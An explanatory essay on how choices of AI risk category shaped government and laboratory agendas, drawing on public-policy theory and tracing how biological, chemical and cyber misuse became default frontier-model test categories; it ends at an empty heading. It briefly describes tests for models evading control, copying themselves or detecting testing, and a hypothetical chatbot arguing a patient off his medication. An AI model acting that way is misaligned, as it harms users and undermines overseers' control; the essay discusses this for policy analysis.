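# How choices of risk category shaped government and laboratory agendas on AI

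## What is a risk category, and how can it set an agenda?

A *risk category* is a named class of AI dangers that an organisation uses to divide its work. Governments and AI developers use categories such as biological misuse, cyber misuse, loss of control and discrimination. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), by researchers at Virginia Tech, Stanford and other institutions, lists 314 risks drawn line by line from eight government policies and 16 company policies. No organisation can assign staff to all 314, so each one picks a few.

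The risk categories an organisation picks largely determine its *agenda*, the short list of problems to which it gives staff, money, tests or law at a given time. A *mandate* is more formal. It is the set of tasks that a law, a minister or a board assigns to a body. In February 2025, for example, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the government's AI institute would study weapons, cyber-attacks and crime and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". This announcement set the institute's mandate, but how many people the institute then assigns to fraud is part of its agenda.

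*Framing* means presenting a problem so that one cause, one culprit and one kind of remedy stand out. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which framed the crash as a technical failure with a technical remedy. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, use the case to argue that more and better engineers might have helped, but somebody also had to change the pressure on them, which is usually a job for regulators and courts.

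### The basic classes

Most classifications start from the cause of the harm. *Misuse* is harm done by a person who uses an AI system for a harmful purpose, such as a fraudster who clones a voice. An *accident* is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended. *Loss of control* is harm done by an AI system acting against the intentions of those responsible for it, in a way they cannot readily stop. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley summit, defines the term more narrowly, reserving it for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *Structural risk* arises when AI changes the incentives around people, so that harm can follow even if nobody misuses anything and every machine works as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is nuclear deterrence.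 If AI helped one state find another's hidden missile submarines, the second state would have a reason to strike early in a crisis, and the war that followed need not involve an AI system.

The boundaries between risk categories are blurry. Negligence, for example, falls somewhere between accident and misuse, a point raised in the comments on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. In the same comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah added that the terms also affect how people assign blame. He observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still hold Boeing responsible, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

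Two further classes are based on evidence and size rather than cause. *Present harms* are those already on record from deployed systems, such as discrimination, fraud or misinformation. *Catastrophic risk* is the possibility of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting damage to society. Both can overlap with the classes based on cause. A criminal who breaks into a hospital network with an AI system's help is committing misuse and causing a present harm, and the same technique used against a national power grid could cause a catastrophe.

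Organisations also confuse matters by using one word for different things. The International AI Safety Report calls a risk "systemic" when it comes from widespread use of AI across society, as with lost jobs. In the EU's AI Act, systemic risk means large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Help with building a biological weapon is therefore a systemic risk under the Act but a "malicious use" risk in the report. The report's scope has also changed. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition left them out to focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capability. The narrower scope was meant to complement other assessments, such as a new United Nations panel, but a minister who reads only the 2026 edition will find no chapter on discrimination.

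### Who does the sorting

A handful of bodies recur in this history.

- The UK AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests leading models before and after release. The AI Security Institute puts its own funding at £66 million a year.
- Its US counterpart, in the Commerce Department, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Until recently it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it gets $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).
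- The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act.
- OpenAI, whose chief executive is Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT.
- Anthropic, under Dario Amodei, makes the Claude models.
- Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis chairs, makes the Gemini models.
- Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a philanthropic funder and a major source of grants for AI safety research.

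Neither of the two national institutes can order a company to do anything. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026), nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to the American centre's findings. The British institute also lacks direct regulatory powers. Their influence comes mostly from what they choose to measure, so their choice of categories matters more than it would for a regulator with statutory powers.

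### What a category does inside an organisation

The first practical effect is on hiring. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noticed that people who worry about misuse look for lessons from specialists in other "dual-use" fields, such as biotechnology, whose results can be used for good or harm, while people who worry about accidents turn to machine-learning scientists and engineers. Structural risk would call for social scientists and historians, who, apart from some economists, had been slow to take an interest. This effect probably reinforces itself, because a team of virologists will find virological problems and can then use them to justify hiring more virologists.

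The choice of staff then shapes the tests. The UK institute lists its research areas as questions, and each question requires different tests. The "Cyber Misuse" question is how much AI systems can assist with attacks. Answering it requires hacking exercises and, ideally, a measure of *uplift*, which is how much an AI system's help increases a person's ability to do a harmful task. Under "Autonomy", the staff ask whether a system can do its own AI research, copy itself or evade control. The autonomy tests involve no human attacker, and a laboratory built for the cyber tests would not produce results for them.

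A familiar label can also cover unfamiliar work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes a consortium of outside organisations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of the American centre. The consortium has six task groups, one of which is devoted to chemical and biological security. Another covers misinformation along with information leaks, flawed reasoning and system vulnerabilities, and works with an intelligence research agency to make language models more useful for intelligence analysis. "Misinformation" there seems to mean mainly factual errors in an analyst's tool, rather than chatbots misleading the public.

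A risk category can also come with a threshold, the result at which somebody has to act. A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy that names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and commits the company to particular steps when a model reaches one. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such documents in 2025. In the same year, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The same doubt about a danger that the framework omits need not trigger any response, however serious the danger, because nobody has agreed in advance what result would require one.

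Finally, a risk category helps determine who is responsible for a problem. In July 2026 the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department that had housed the AI Security Institute. The institute and AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and online safety went to the culture department, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* adds that the culture department also took on misinformation, and that AI regulation went to the business department. A complaint about an AI system in Britain could now go to at least three departments, depending on how the sender categorises the problem.

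### One false medical claim, four files

In a hypothetical case, a man with high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether he still needs his tablets. The chatbot tells him, wrongly, that a supplement does the same job. He objects, the chatbot answers each objection, and after twenty minutes he throws the tablets away. The transcript reaches the developer and later a government office, and someone at each has to decide what kind of problem it shows.

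If they call it misinformation, the problem is a false sentence. The developer's content-policy staff take the case and test the model on medical questions with known answers to see how often it gets them wrong. In Britain, the culture department would be responsible, and online-safety law would apply to the extent that it covers a private exchange between one person and a machine. The twenty minutes of argument barely affect this assessment, because a single false sentence would get the same score.

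If the case is classed as persuasion, the problem lies entirely in the twenty-minute conversation. Researchers ask volunteers how strongly they hold a belief, have them talk with the model, ask again, and compare the shift with that of a control group. The measurement can ignore whether the belief is true, since a model may move people towards true beliefs by the same means. This is work for social scientists. The AI Security Institute, which has a research area called "Human Influence", has run large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people and published the results in *Science*. The institute belongs to the Cabinet Office, so classing the case as persuasion also changes which minister is responsible. Little law applies. The EU's AI Act bans purposefully manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but this is hard to apply to a chatbot that nobody built to deceive.

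If the company treated the matter as product safety, lawyers and clinicians would take over. They would ask whether it had sold something unfit for a use it could foresee, and they would want a rate of harmful answers, weighted by how badly each could hurt a patient. Product liability law would apply, and perhaps medical-device rules. Developers had partly anticipated this. OpenAI's 2024 usage policy barred tailored medical advice without review by a qualified professional, and Google barred the unlicensed practice of medicine with its Gemma models. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* places such rules in a group called "Operational Misuses", next to automated decision-making. The word "misuse" suggests that the fault lies with whoever deployed the model or typed the question, although the man in the example only asked about his tablets.

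The last possibility is *misalignment*, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended. Alignment researchers would treat the blood pressure as incidental and ask why the model kept arguing, and whether its training had rewarded longer conversations or answers that users liked. They would ask it the same medical question in neutral wording, because a correct answer would suggest that the false claim did not come from missing information. They would also look for similar behaviour in tax advice. If they found it, the remedy would be to retrain the model, and a medical regulator would have no obvious role.

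Expert classifications do not settle which file is right. The scheme of Bengio and colleagues places "influence and manipulation" under malicious use, though the example contains no malicious person. It places misleading advice under malfunctions and excessive trust in AI output under systemic risks. An organisation could open all four files, and a large developer might. If ten thousand people had thrown away their tablets, the problem would get attention under any category. The choice of category probably matters most when cases are few, the evidence is ambiguous and there are only enough staff for one file.

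### Training compute

All of these tests require someone to examine what a finished model does. Lawmakers have also wanted a line that they can draw earlier, and for that they have used *training compute*, the total number of arithmetical operations that computers carry out to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. (Confusingly, "compute" can also mean the chips themselves, or their speed in operations per second.) Engineers estimate the total for a language model with a rule of thumb:

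$$\text{training operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words in its training text. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training procedure corrects the model. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about $6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{13}$, or $6 \times 10^{24}$, operations. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above $10^{25}$ operations, so this model would fall somewhat below the threshold.

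Operations are a better measure than money or machine-hours because chips get cheaper and faster, while a given training run takes about the same number of operations on any chip. Developers can also calculate the number before training starts. But it doesn't indicate what kind of danger a model poses, and it has become a weaker guide to capability. Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements have come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training and from extra computation while a model is in use, which is not counted in the training total.

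### Category or danger?

It is hard to tell whether a risk category moves money and attention or whether both follow the danger itself. The British government's behaviour shows why. At the end of 2026, it turned its attention to the risk of losing control of AI. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He also promised to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, whose staff believed that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain".

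One reading is that the danger grew and officials noticed. AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and Burnham said that there had been more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. But the institute already had research areas called "Control", "Autonomy" and "Alignment", so it had people whose job was to produce findings of this sort. A body with the same budget but a staff of discrimination lawyers would have written the prime minister a different letter. Other explanations are also possible, since a change of government or a coming summit can change both a risk category and a budget without either one causing the other.

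Scholars of public policy have theories about how a problem's definition moves it up an agenda. The history of AI policy also offers some rough experiments, in cases where the risk category and the danger changed independently. A minister can rename an institute without changing the models it tests, and a danger can grow for years before any institution is given a mandate to address it.

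## What does public policy research say about how problem definitions move agendas?

Political scientists usually begin accounts of problem definition with E. E. Schattschneider's 1960 book *The Semi-Sovereign People*. He argued that political opponents, unlike college debaters, don't agree on the motion in advance. They fight over it, because whoever sets it gains a large advantage. "The definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power", he wrote (quoted on Quotewise). According to *E. E. Schattschneider*, a handbook entry on the book, he also saw politics as a struggle between the "privatization" and "socialization" of issues. The side that is winning a conflict tries to keep it private, while the losing side tries to involve bystanders.

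*Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) reviews decades of research, which mostly found that officials do not simply take the worst problems first. Poverty became a public issue in the United States in the 1960s although conditions had not worsened. People had come to see it as something a government could fix rather than as private misfortune. In another of Cairney's examples, a government that treats smoking as a health problem restricts tobacco, while one that treats it as an economic matter supports the industry.

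### What a frame contains

Robert Entman, a communication scholar, tried to explain how a description can have this effect. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) lists four things that someone who frames an issue can do: define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. American news reports during the cold war often did all four. They identified a foreign civil war as a problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned "atheistic aggression" and suggested American support for the other side as the remedy.

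What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman argues that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news offered two responses to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war now, or sanctions now with war probably later. Leading politicians had tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation, so journalists didn't treat it as newsworthy. It then won few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to discuss it. A debate over how dangerous a model must be before its developer adds safeguards against weapons-making could similarly leave out discrimination, even if the participants disagreed fiercely about the threshold.

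The cleanest evidence that wording can change a decision comes from an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. Programme A would save 200 for certain. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so on average it would also save

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 600 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0 = 200.$$

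When experimenters offered people a choice between saving 200 of 600 lives for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72 per cent took the certain option. When the experimenters described the same programmes by the number who would die (400 for certain, or a two-thirds chance of 600), 22 per cent took the certain option.

The experiment kept the facts the same and changed only the description, which almost never happens in government. But each volunteer read only one description and had no adviser arguing for another, whereas a minister usually hears several. Entman himself warns that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anybody, because readers bring their own ideas to the text.

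### Stone's causal stories

Deborah Stone's "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989) focuses on the part of a frame that assigns blame. Stone argues that people who want a government to act tell a story about who caused the harm and who should therefore put it right. Cairney lists several cases where a new story of this kind preceded a change in policy. For instance, studies of workplace injuries moved the blame from workers to employers, and studies of road deaths moved it from careless drivers to car manufacturers.

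Stone sorts causal stories by two questions: whether someone was guiding the action, and whether anyone intended the result.

| | Intended result | Unintended result |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone guided the action** | Intentional cause | Inadvertent cause |
| **Nobody guided it directly** | Mechanical cause | Accidental cause |

*Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter in an open textbook on public administration, gives examples of four kinds of cause. A hurricane is an accidental cause. Cigarette makers who kept selling after they had evidence of the harm are an intentional cause. Inadvertent causes are well-meant actions with unintended side effects, such as an American school law that was meant to raise standards in reading and maths but led teachers to neglect art and history. Mechanical causes are people or machines that carry out somebody else's will, such as an official who applies a rule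 to the letter without using judgement.

The same event can support two accounts of what went wrong. In 2018 Hawaii sent a false warning of an incoming missile. An employee's error caused the alert, but officials blamed a flaw in the system for the delay in correcting it.

Stone's table can be used to classify AI problems, although she was not writing about AI. Where a problem is placed in the table implies who is to blame, what the remedy is and which agency should apply it.

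| AI problem | Cause | Culprit | Remedy | Likely agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses a model to plan an attack | Intentional | The terrorist | Safeguards in the model, surveillance, prosecution | Security services |
| A benefits algorithm wrongly flags one ethnic group | Inadvertent | The department that bought it without checking | Audits, appeals, compensation | Equality or data-protection regulator |
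| A model escapes its developer's control | Accidental | Nobody | Research on control, containment, emergency plans | Technical institute |
| Employers replace staff with AI | Mechanical | Employers, acting through software | Redundancy rules, collective bargaining, taxes | Labour ministry |

The terrorist's case is politically the easiest because nobody defends the culprit, the agencies already exist, and the developer can side with the government by helping with the tests. Biological and cyber misuse both fit this description. A lawyer for the victims could still argue that the developer caused the harm inadvertently by releasing a model without adequate safeguards. The company would then be a defendant, and the remedy would be liability or licensing. Both accounts can be true of the same attack, so the table suggests that developers will prefer the one about the terrorist.

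For the benefits algorithm, much depends on what counts as proof. Cairney reports Stone's observation that American civil rights policy changed when the measure of racism changed. Complainants once had to show that someone meant to discriminate, but later they could use statistics to show that a selection process could not have produced its results by chance. A biased algorithm would probably pass the older test, because it could be biased without anyone intending harm. Under the statistical test, a regulator could act on outcome data. The case might also move to the mechanical cell if ministers had ordered a cut in payments and caseworkers stopped every claim that the software flagged. The blame would then lie with the ministers, and an audit of the software would not address their decision.

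Loss of control doesn't fit the table well. Stone's mechanical causes have "no will of their own", and humans have designed or trained them to produce certain results. An escaped model would also have been trained, but it would produce results that nobody wanted. People who see that as an accident will ask engineers for a fix, while those who see it as carelessness by a company in a hurry will ask for a regulator with fines. The blame for the Uber crash shifted in this way. Others may believe that the model has goals of its own and is itself the culprit, a possibility Stone had no reason to provide for. They tend to favor the remedies they would use against an enemy, including an international agreement to stop anyone from building such a system.

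Job loss can also move to a different cell. A minister who describes automation as something nobody controls is telling an accidental story, which leads to retraining and unemployment benefit and leaves out the employer's role. These placements are predictions about how people will argue, and they give little basis for predicting who will win.

### Windows and ready-made solutions

A good story about a problem may still have no effect if it arrives at the wrong time. In his 1984 book on agendas, John Kingdon described three largely independent streams. The problem stream consists of the statistics, complaints and disasters that get officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often for years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government and shifts in public mood. Major change becomes likely when the three streams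 meet. Kingdon called this a window, and windows tend to close quickly.

According to Cairney, Kingdon also thought that an issue becomes a problem only once people believe something can and should be done about it. This gives an advantage to whoever has a solution ready. If a cyber-attack is in the news, an expert with a working test of AI models' hacking ability can offer it to a minister the same week. An expert on job loss who first needs two years to design a survey will probably miss that chance, even if job loss turns out to be the larger harm.

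Kingdon distinguished the governmental agenda, the problems officials are paying serious attention to, from the decision agenda, the problems about to receive an active decision. Many AI risks have reached the governmental agenda, at least in the sense that ministers mention them in speeches.

### Long stability and sudden change

In a 1993 book, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why most policies hardly change for years and a few then change very fast. In their theory, a *policy image* is the way people understand and discuss a policy, and a *venue* is an institution with authority to decide about it, such as a ministry, a court or a committee of Congress. When a small group of specialists controls the venue and nearly everyone accepts an image that supports the group, it has a *policy monopoly*. The group can often keep outsiders away by presenting the subject as technical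 or dull.

In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) use limits on attention to explain why policy usually changes in small steps but occasionally changes a great deal. A government handles thousands of issues at once by leaving each to its own specialists, who adjust policy gradually and absorb most pressure for change. The president and Congress can deal with only a few issues at a time. When an issue reaches them, newcomers bring different ideas and attract others, and a modest initial push can produce a large result. They compare this to grains falling slowly onto a pile of sand until one starts a landslide.

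American nuclear power went through the full sequence. After the Second World War the public associated it with cheap electricity and technical progress, and left the details to industry experts and the Atomic Energy Commission. From the late 1960s environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists raised doubts about safety and used public hearings on reactor licences to spread them. In the 1970s negative press articles began to outnumber positive ones, and more committees of Congress took an interest. *Cultural Change and Policy Images in Policy Subsystems* notes that Baumgartner and Jones found the image of nuclear power had turned negative before the conflict widened.

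Opponents who cannot change how an issue is understood in one venue can take it to another. Cairney describes American environmental groups that kept losing at a federal regulator and took their case to members of Congress who had not been involved. Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in 1969, which gave the groups better access to the courts and prepared the way for a new Environmental Protection Agency.

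Institutions created by a burst of attention tend to outlast it. Enthusiasm for nuclear power in the 1940s led governments to support an industry that was hard to dislodge when opinion turned against it about twenty years later. Similarly, if a government founds an AI institute in a year of alarm, its successors could still be working through the same list of dangers long after the alarm has passed. The few people who can run or understand tests of advanced models also resemble a policy monopoly in some ways, although such a group need not frame its subject badly.

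### Three manifestos

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, uses the term *sociotechnical imaginaries* for visions of a desirable future that a society shares, builds into its institutions and expects science and technology to deliver. An imaginary is broader than a frame because it includes ideas about who should hold power and what progress is for.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, apply the idea to AI risk. They compare three texts, each standing for a camp:

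- *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could cause human extinction.
- *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development.
- The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm that technology does to marginalised communities.

They read each text for its vision of the future, its account of the social order, the role it gives to science and technology, and how much room it leaves for human choice. The three texts disagree even about what the problem is. MIRI fears systems that will pursue their own goals at humanity's expense, and wants governments to build a global "off switch". Andreessen sees stagnation as the enemy and blames regulators and sceptics for it. DAIR sees AI research as serving those who already have power, and wants affected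 communities to help choose the research questions, to be paid for their work and to have the right to refuse a harmful system.

Oldenburg and Papyshev also find that all three present the future as more or less settled unless people adopt the author's remedy, which leaves little room for other kinds of policy. They argue that similar assumptions have entered government documents, such as the American executive order of 2023, which used a threshold of $10^{26}$ training operations. In their view, the threshold makes computing power a stand-in for danger and draws attention away from economic and social causes.

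This comparison is a useful map of the arguments, but it cannot show that any of the three camps influenced a government. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare one text per camp and chose the camps by their views on risk, so they were bound to find that the camps differ about risk. They don't examine how officials chose between options. Officials could have picked a compute threshold because it was practical, without accepting any narrative about extinction. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, whether by lobbying, the media or some other route, and they suggest interviews as the next step.

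Studies that rely on documents can also misjudge what an organisation works on, because a published research agenda is a poor guide to what its staff actually do. Oldenburg and Papyshev, for example, describe bias as one of the topics of Britain's AI Security Institute and take this as evidence of a fairly balanced approach, although the institute's mandate had excluded bias since February 2025.

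They propose that governments keep systematic records of harm from AI, test policies on a small scale and revise them. This would also favour some categories of risk, because a catastrophe that has never happened leaves no records. They answer that officials can treat such scenarios as hypotheses to test, but concede that it is still unclear how far society can learn from smaller failures before a large one.

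### Why these theories are hard to test

A theory of agenda-setting is much easier to fit to a past decision than to use to predict the next one. Baumgartner and colleagues allow that a sudden change in policy may follow either a single great shock or a slow accumulation of minor events, and almost any history contains one or the other. Their search for this pattern in American budgets since the Second World War is a fair test of whether spending moves in jumps, but it doesn't show whether a new policy image caused a given jump.

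American crime policy shows how hard it is to identify what caused a policy change. Between 1969 and 1972, federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms. Press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings had all risen together, crime itself was rising, and riots had broken out in many cities. Baumgartner and colleagues write that nobody can say which of the three kinds of attention was the main cause, since each fed the others. *Nuclear Energy* (2006), a history of civil nuclear power in the UK, tested the theory and found "some validation" for the link between image and venue, but found the model weak on outside events, international influences and social norms.

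Perhaps powerful interests choose the frames and would have won with any others. Entman calls the frame in a news story "the imprint of power", a record of who won the competition to define the issue. In the Iraq example, politicians had already agreed to leave negotiation out, and the news coverage then helped keep it out, so the frame was partly an effect and partly a cause. Frames probably have the most independent influence when powerful interests are divided or haven't yet noticed what is at stake.

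### Four checks

These weaknesses suggest four questions to ask of any case in which a risk category seems to have decided an agenda.

1. *Did the category come before the money?* A category that appears after the budget is probably just a label for it. In the nuclear case the image changed first, which at least allows it to be a cause. The order of events cannot prove the point, however, because one meeting may settle both the name and the budget and officials may announce them months apart.

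2. *Would the risk evidence of the day have led to the same choice?* If the tests and incidents known at the time already pointed to one danger above the others, there is little left for the category to explain. Only evidence that the officials could have had should count. A danger that looks obvious in 2026 may have been a guess in 2023.

3. *What happened where somebody classified the same risk differently?* This is the nearest that real policy comes to the experiment with the 600 patients. Two governments, or two companies, face much the same technology and file it under different headings. If they then test and spend alike, the headings did not matter much. If they diverge, the category is a suspect, along with everything else that differs between them.

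4. *Did staff, budget or law change, or only words?* Entman's warning about frames in texts applies to speeches, strategies and new names on doors. Real changes can also take a year or two to show, so a lack of them soon after an announcement is weak evidence.

The second check is the hardest to apply because nobody can rerun a year with a different category. It also matters most, because a real and growing danger would easily pass the other three if one government had noticed it before another.

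### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that officials responded to a real danger. If so, attention should rise after test results or incidents, and organisations that use different categories should move in the same direction. This explanation would not easily account for a category that keeps its staff and money while the evidence for it weakens.

If *commercial interest* shaped the choice of risk category, companies would favour categories whose remedies are cheap for them or expensive for their competitors, and would lose enthusiasm when a category threatened a product. This motive is difficult to separate from sincere belief. A company may believe that terrorists are the main danger and also find that view convenient because terrorists are not its customers.

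The effect of a *change of government* is easier to trace because its date is known. Cairney argues that officials depend on the same specialists whichever party is in power, so a new government should rarely produce radical change in a technical field. If a government drops an AI category within weeks of an election, ordinary politics is the more likely cause, especially if the new ministers have also removed similar language from policies unrelated to AI.

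Finally, a risk may rise on the agenda because it *fits an existing agency*. Governments find it easier to give a new task to people who already have a budget, legal powers and security clearances than to create a new body. Cairney notes that officials may not regard a problem as legitimately theirs if the state has never dealt with it before. This is only partly an alternative to explaining agendas by risk categories, because every agency's mandate began with someone deciding how to divide up problems. If biological misuse goes to the security services because they already employ biologists, someone must once have decided that biology was a security matter.

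## Why did biological, chemical and cyber misuse become the default categories for frontier AI?

Between May and December 2023, biological, chemical and cyber misuse became the standard dangers to test for in *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The evidence for all three was thin, and the people who chose them mostly admitted it. They were preparing for models they expected two or three years later.

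### From toxic molecules to government policy

The best-known early example came from chemistry. In 2022 researchers used a drug-discovery system to search for toxic molecules, and it proposed more than 40,000, some of them known chemical weapons. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, nobody made or tested any of them, so the toxicity of the new ones was only a prediction.

This was an odd precedent for rules about chatbots, because the system was a specialised tool for chemists. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues cited the study as a sign that the ability to help design chemical or biological weapons was "starting to emerge". But they limited "frontier AI" to general-purpose models and suggested that more targeted rules might suit narrow systems like the one in the study.

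In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) had given a broader list of nine dangerous capabilities: hacking, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building other AI systems, awareness of being tested, and spreading copies of itself. The paper counted a harm as extreme if it killed tens of thousands of people, caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or disrupted politics on a similar scale, for instance by badly eroding public debate. It left out structural risks because tests of a model reveal little about harms that depend on the society around the model. Allan Dafoe, who had helped to define structural risk in 2019, was a co-author.

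Anderljung and colleagues cut the list to four examples in July: biological or chemical weapons, personalised disinformation, cyber-attacks and evading human control. They wrote that models then in use did "not yet appear" to have such capabilities. Seven people worked on both papers, so the overlap between the lists is unsurprising.

The White House followed on 21 July with voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. In White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to *red-team* new models, which means probing them for dangerous behaviour before release. They would give "significant attention" to five areas:

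- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- cyber capabilities
- the use of tools, including control of physical systems
- the ability of models to copy themselves
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

The accompanying fact sheet gave "biosecurity and cybersecurity" as examples of the most significant risks, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). Eight more companies joined in September, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

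Four days after the first announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the clearest account of why biology should come first. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), submitted to a Senate subcommittee, grouped AI's risks by how soon they might arrive. Bias, privacy and misinformation were short-term risks. Misuse of AI for large-scale destruction, "particularly in the domain of biology", was a medium-term risk that could arrive in two to three years. Losing control of autonomous systems was a long-term risk. Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on the medium term and wanted national security risks tested first because they were imminent and severe.

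Amodei called long-term risks "hard to approach from a policy perspective" because they were abstract and distant, and thought it might be best to approach them indirectly, using nearer dangers as practice. He didn't claim that loss of control mattered less. His testimony is unusually direct evidence that a risk's place on the agenda was affected by how easily officials could work on it. The testimony can't have caused the White House list, which came first, although he mentioned that Anthropic had recently briefed government officials on its biological findings.

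Developers then wrote the categories into their own rules. In September, Anthropic (2023) adopted its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which covered misuse involving cyber-attacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), and models that act and copy themselves autonomously. Anthropic loosely modelled its safety levels on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, and made tests for bioweapons risk its "first area of effort". The policy left bias and misinformation to other work. Its definition of catastrophe kept the earlier paper's criteria of deaths and financial damage, with a lower threshold for deaths, but dropped political disruption. The definition also required the AI model to cause the damage directly.

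OpenAI (2023) followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework*, which had four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion (which OpenAI later dropped) and model autonomy. Between the two publications, President Biden signed an executive order that used a similar list to define dangerous models.

By May 2024, when governments and companies met at a summit in Seoul, these categories were familiar enough to leave unstated. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen organisations promised to set thresholds for "severe risks" without naming any type of misuse. A statement by ministers from 27 countries and the EU, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), names chemical and biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight, but not cyber-attacks.

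In October 2024 the White House issued a National Security Memorandum on AI that set deadlines for testing models for specific risks. According to RAND, an American research organisation, it gave the US AI Safety Institute (as the American centre was then called) 180 days to arrange voluntary tests of at least two frontier models. These would include tests of whether the models could speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons. The institute and the departments of Energy and Homeland Security had 210 days to plan classified tests for the same dangers.

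| Document | Biological and chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Cyber | Autonomy or loss of control | Other dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Biological weapons, as an example | Not named | Yes | Yes | Persuasion, political strategy |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Both | Not named | Yes | Yes | Disinformation |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Both | Radiological only | Yes | Self-copying | Bias, discrimination |
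| Amodei, July 2023 | Both, biology first | Both | Yes | Yes, as a long-term risk | Bias, privacy, misinformation, jobs |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Both, biology first | Both | Yes | Yes | None |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Both | Both | Yes | Yes | Persuasion |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | "Severe risks" |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Both | Not named | Not named | Yes | None as a severe risk |
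| National Security Memorandum, October 2024, as RAND describes it | Both | Not in RAND's account | Not in RAND's account | Not in RAND's account | Supply chains |

RAND's account focuses on research tasks and is not exhaustive, so the gaps in the last row are weak evidence of what the memorandum leaves out. In the other rows, every document that names any danger includes biological weapons. Bias appears in the White House commitments and the testimony, but not in the later documents, where developers define catastrophe by deaths and financial damage.

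### Why these categories and not others?

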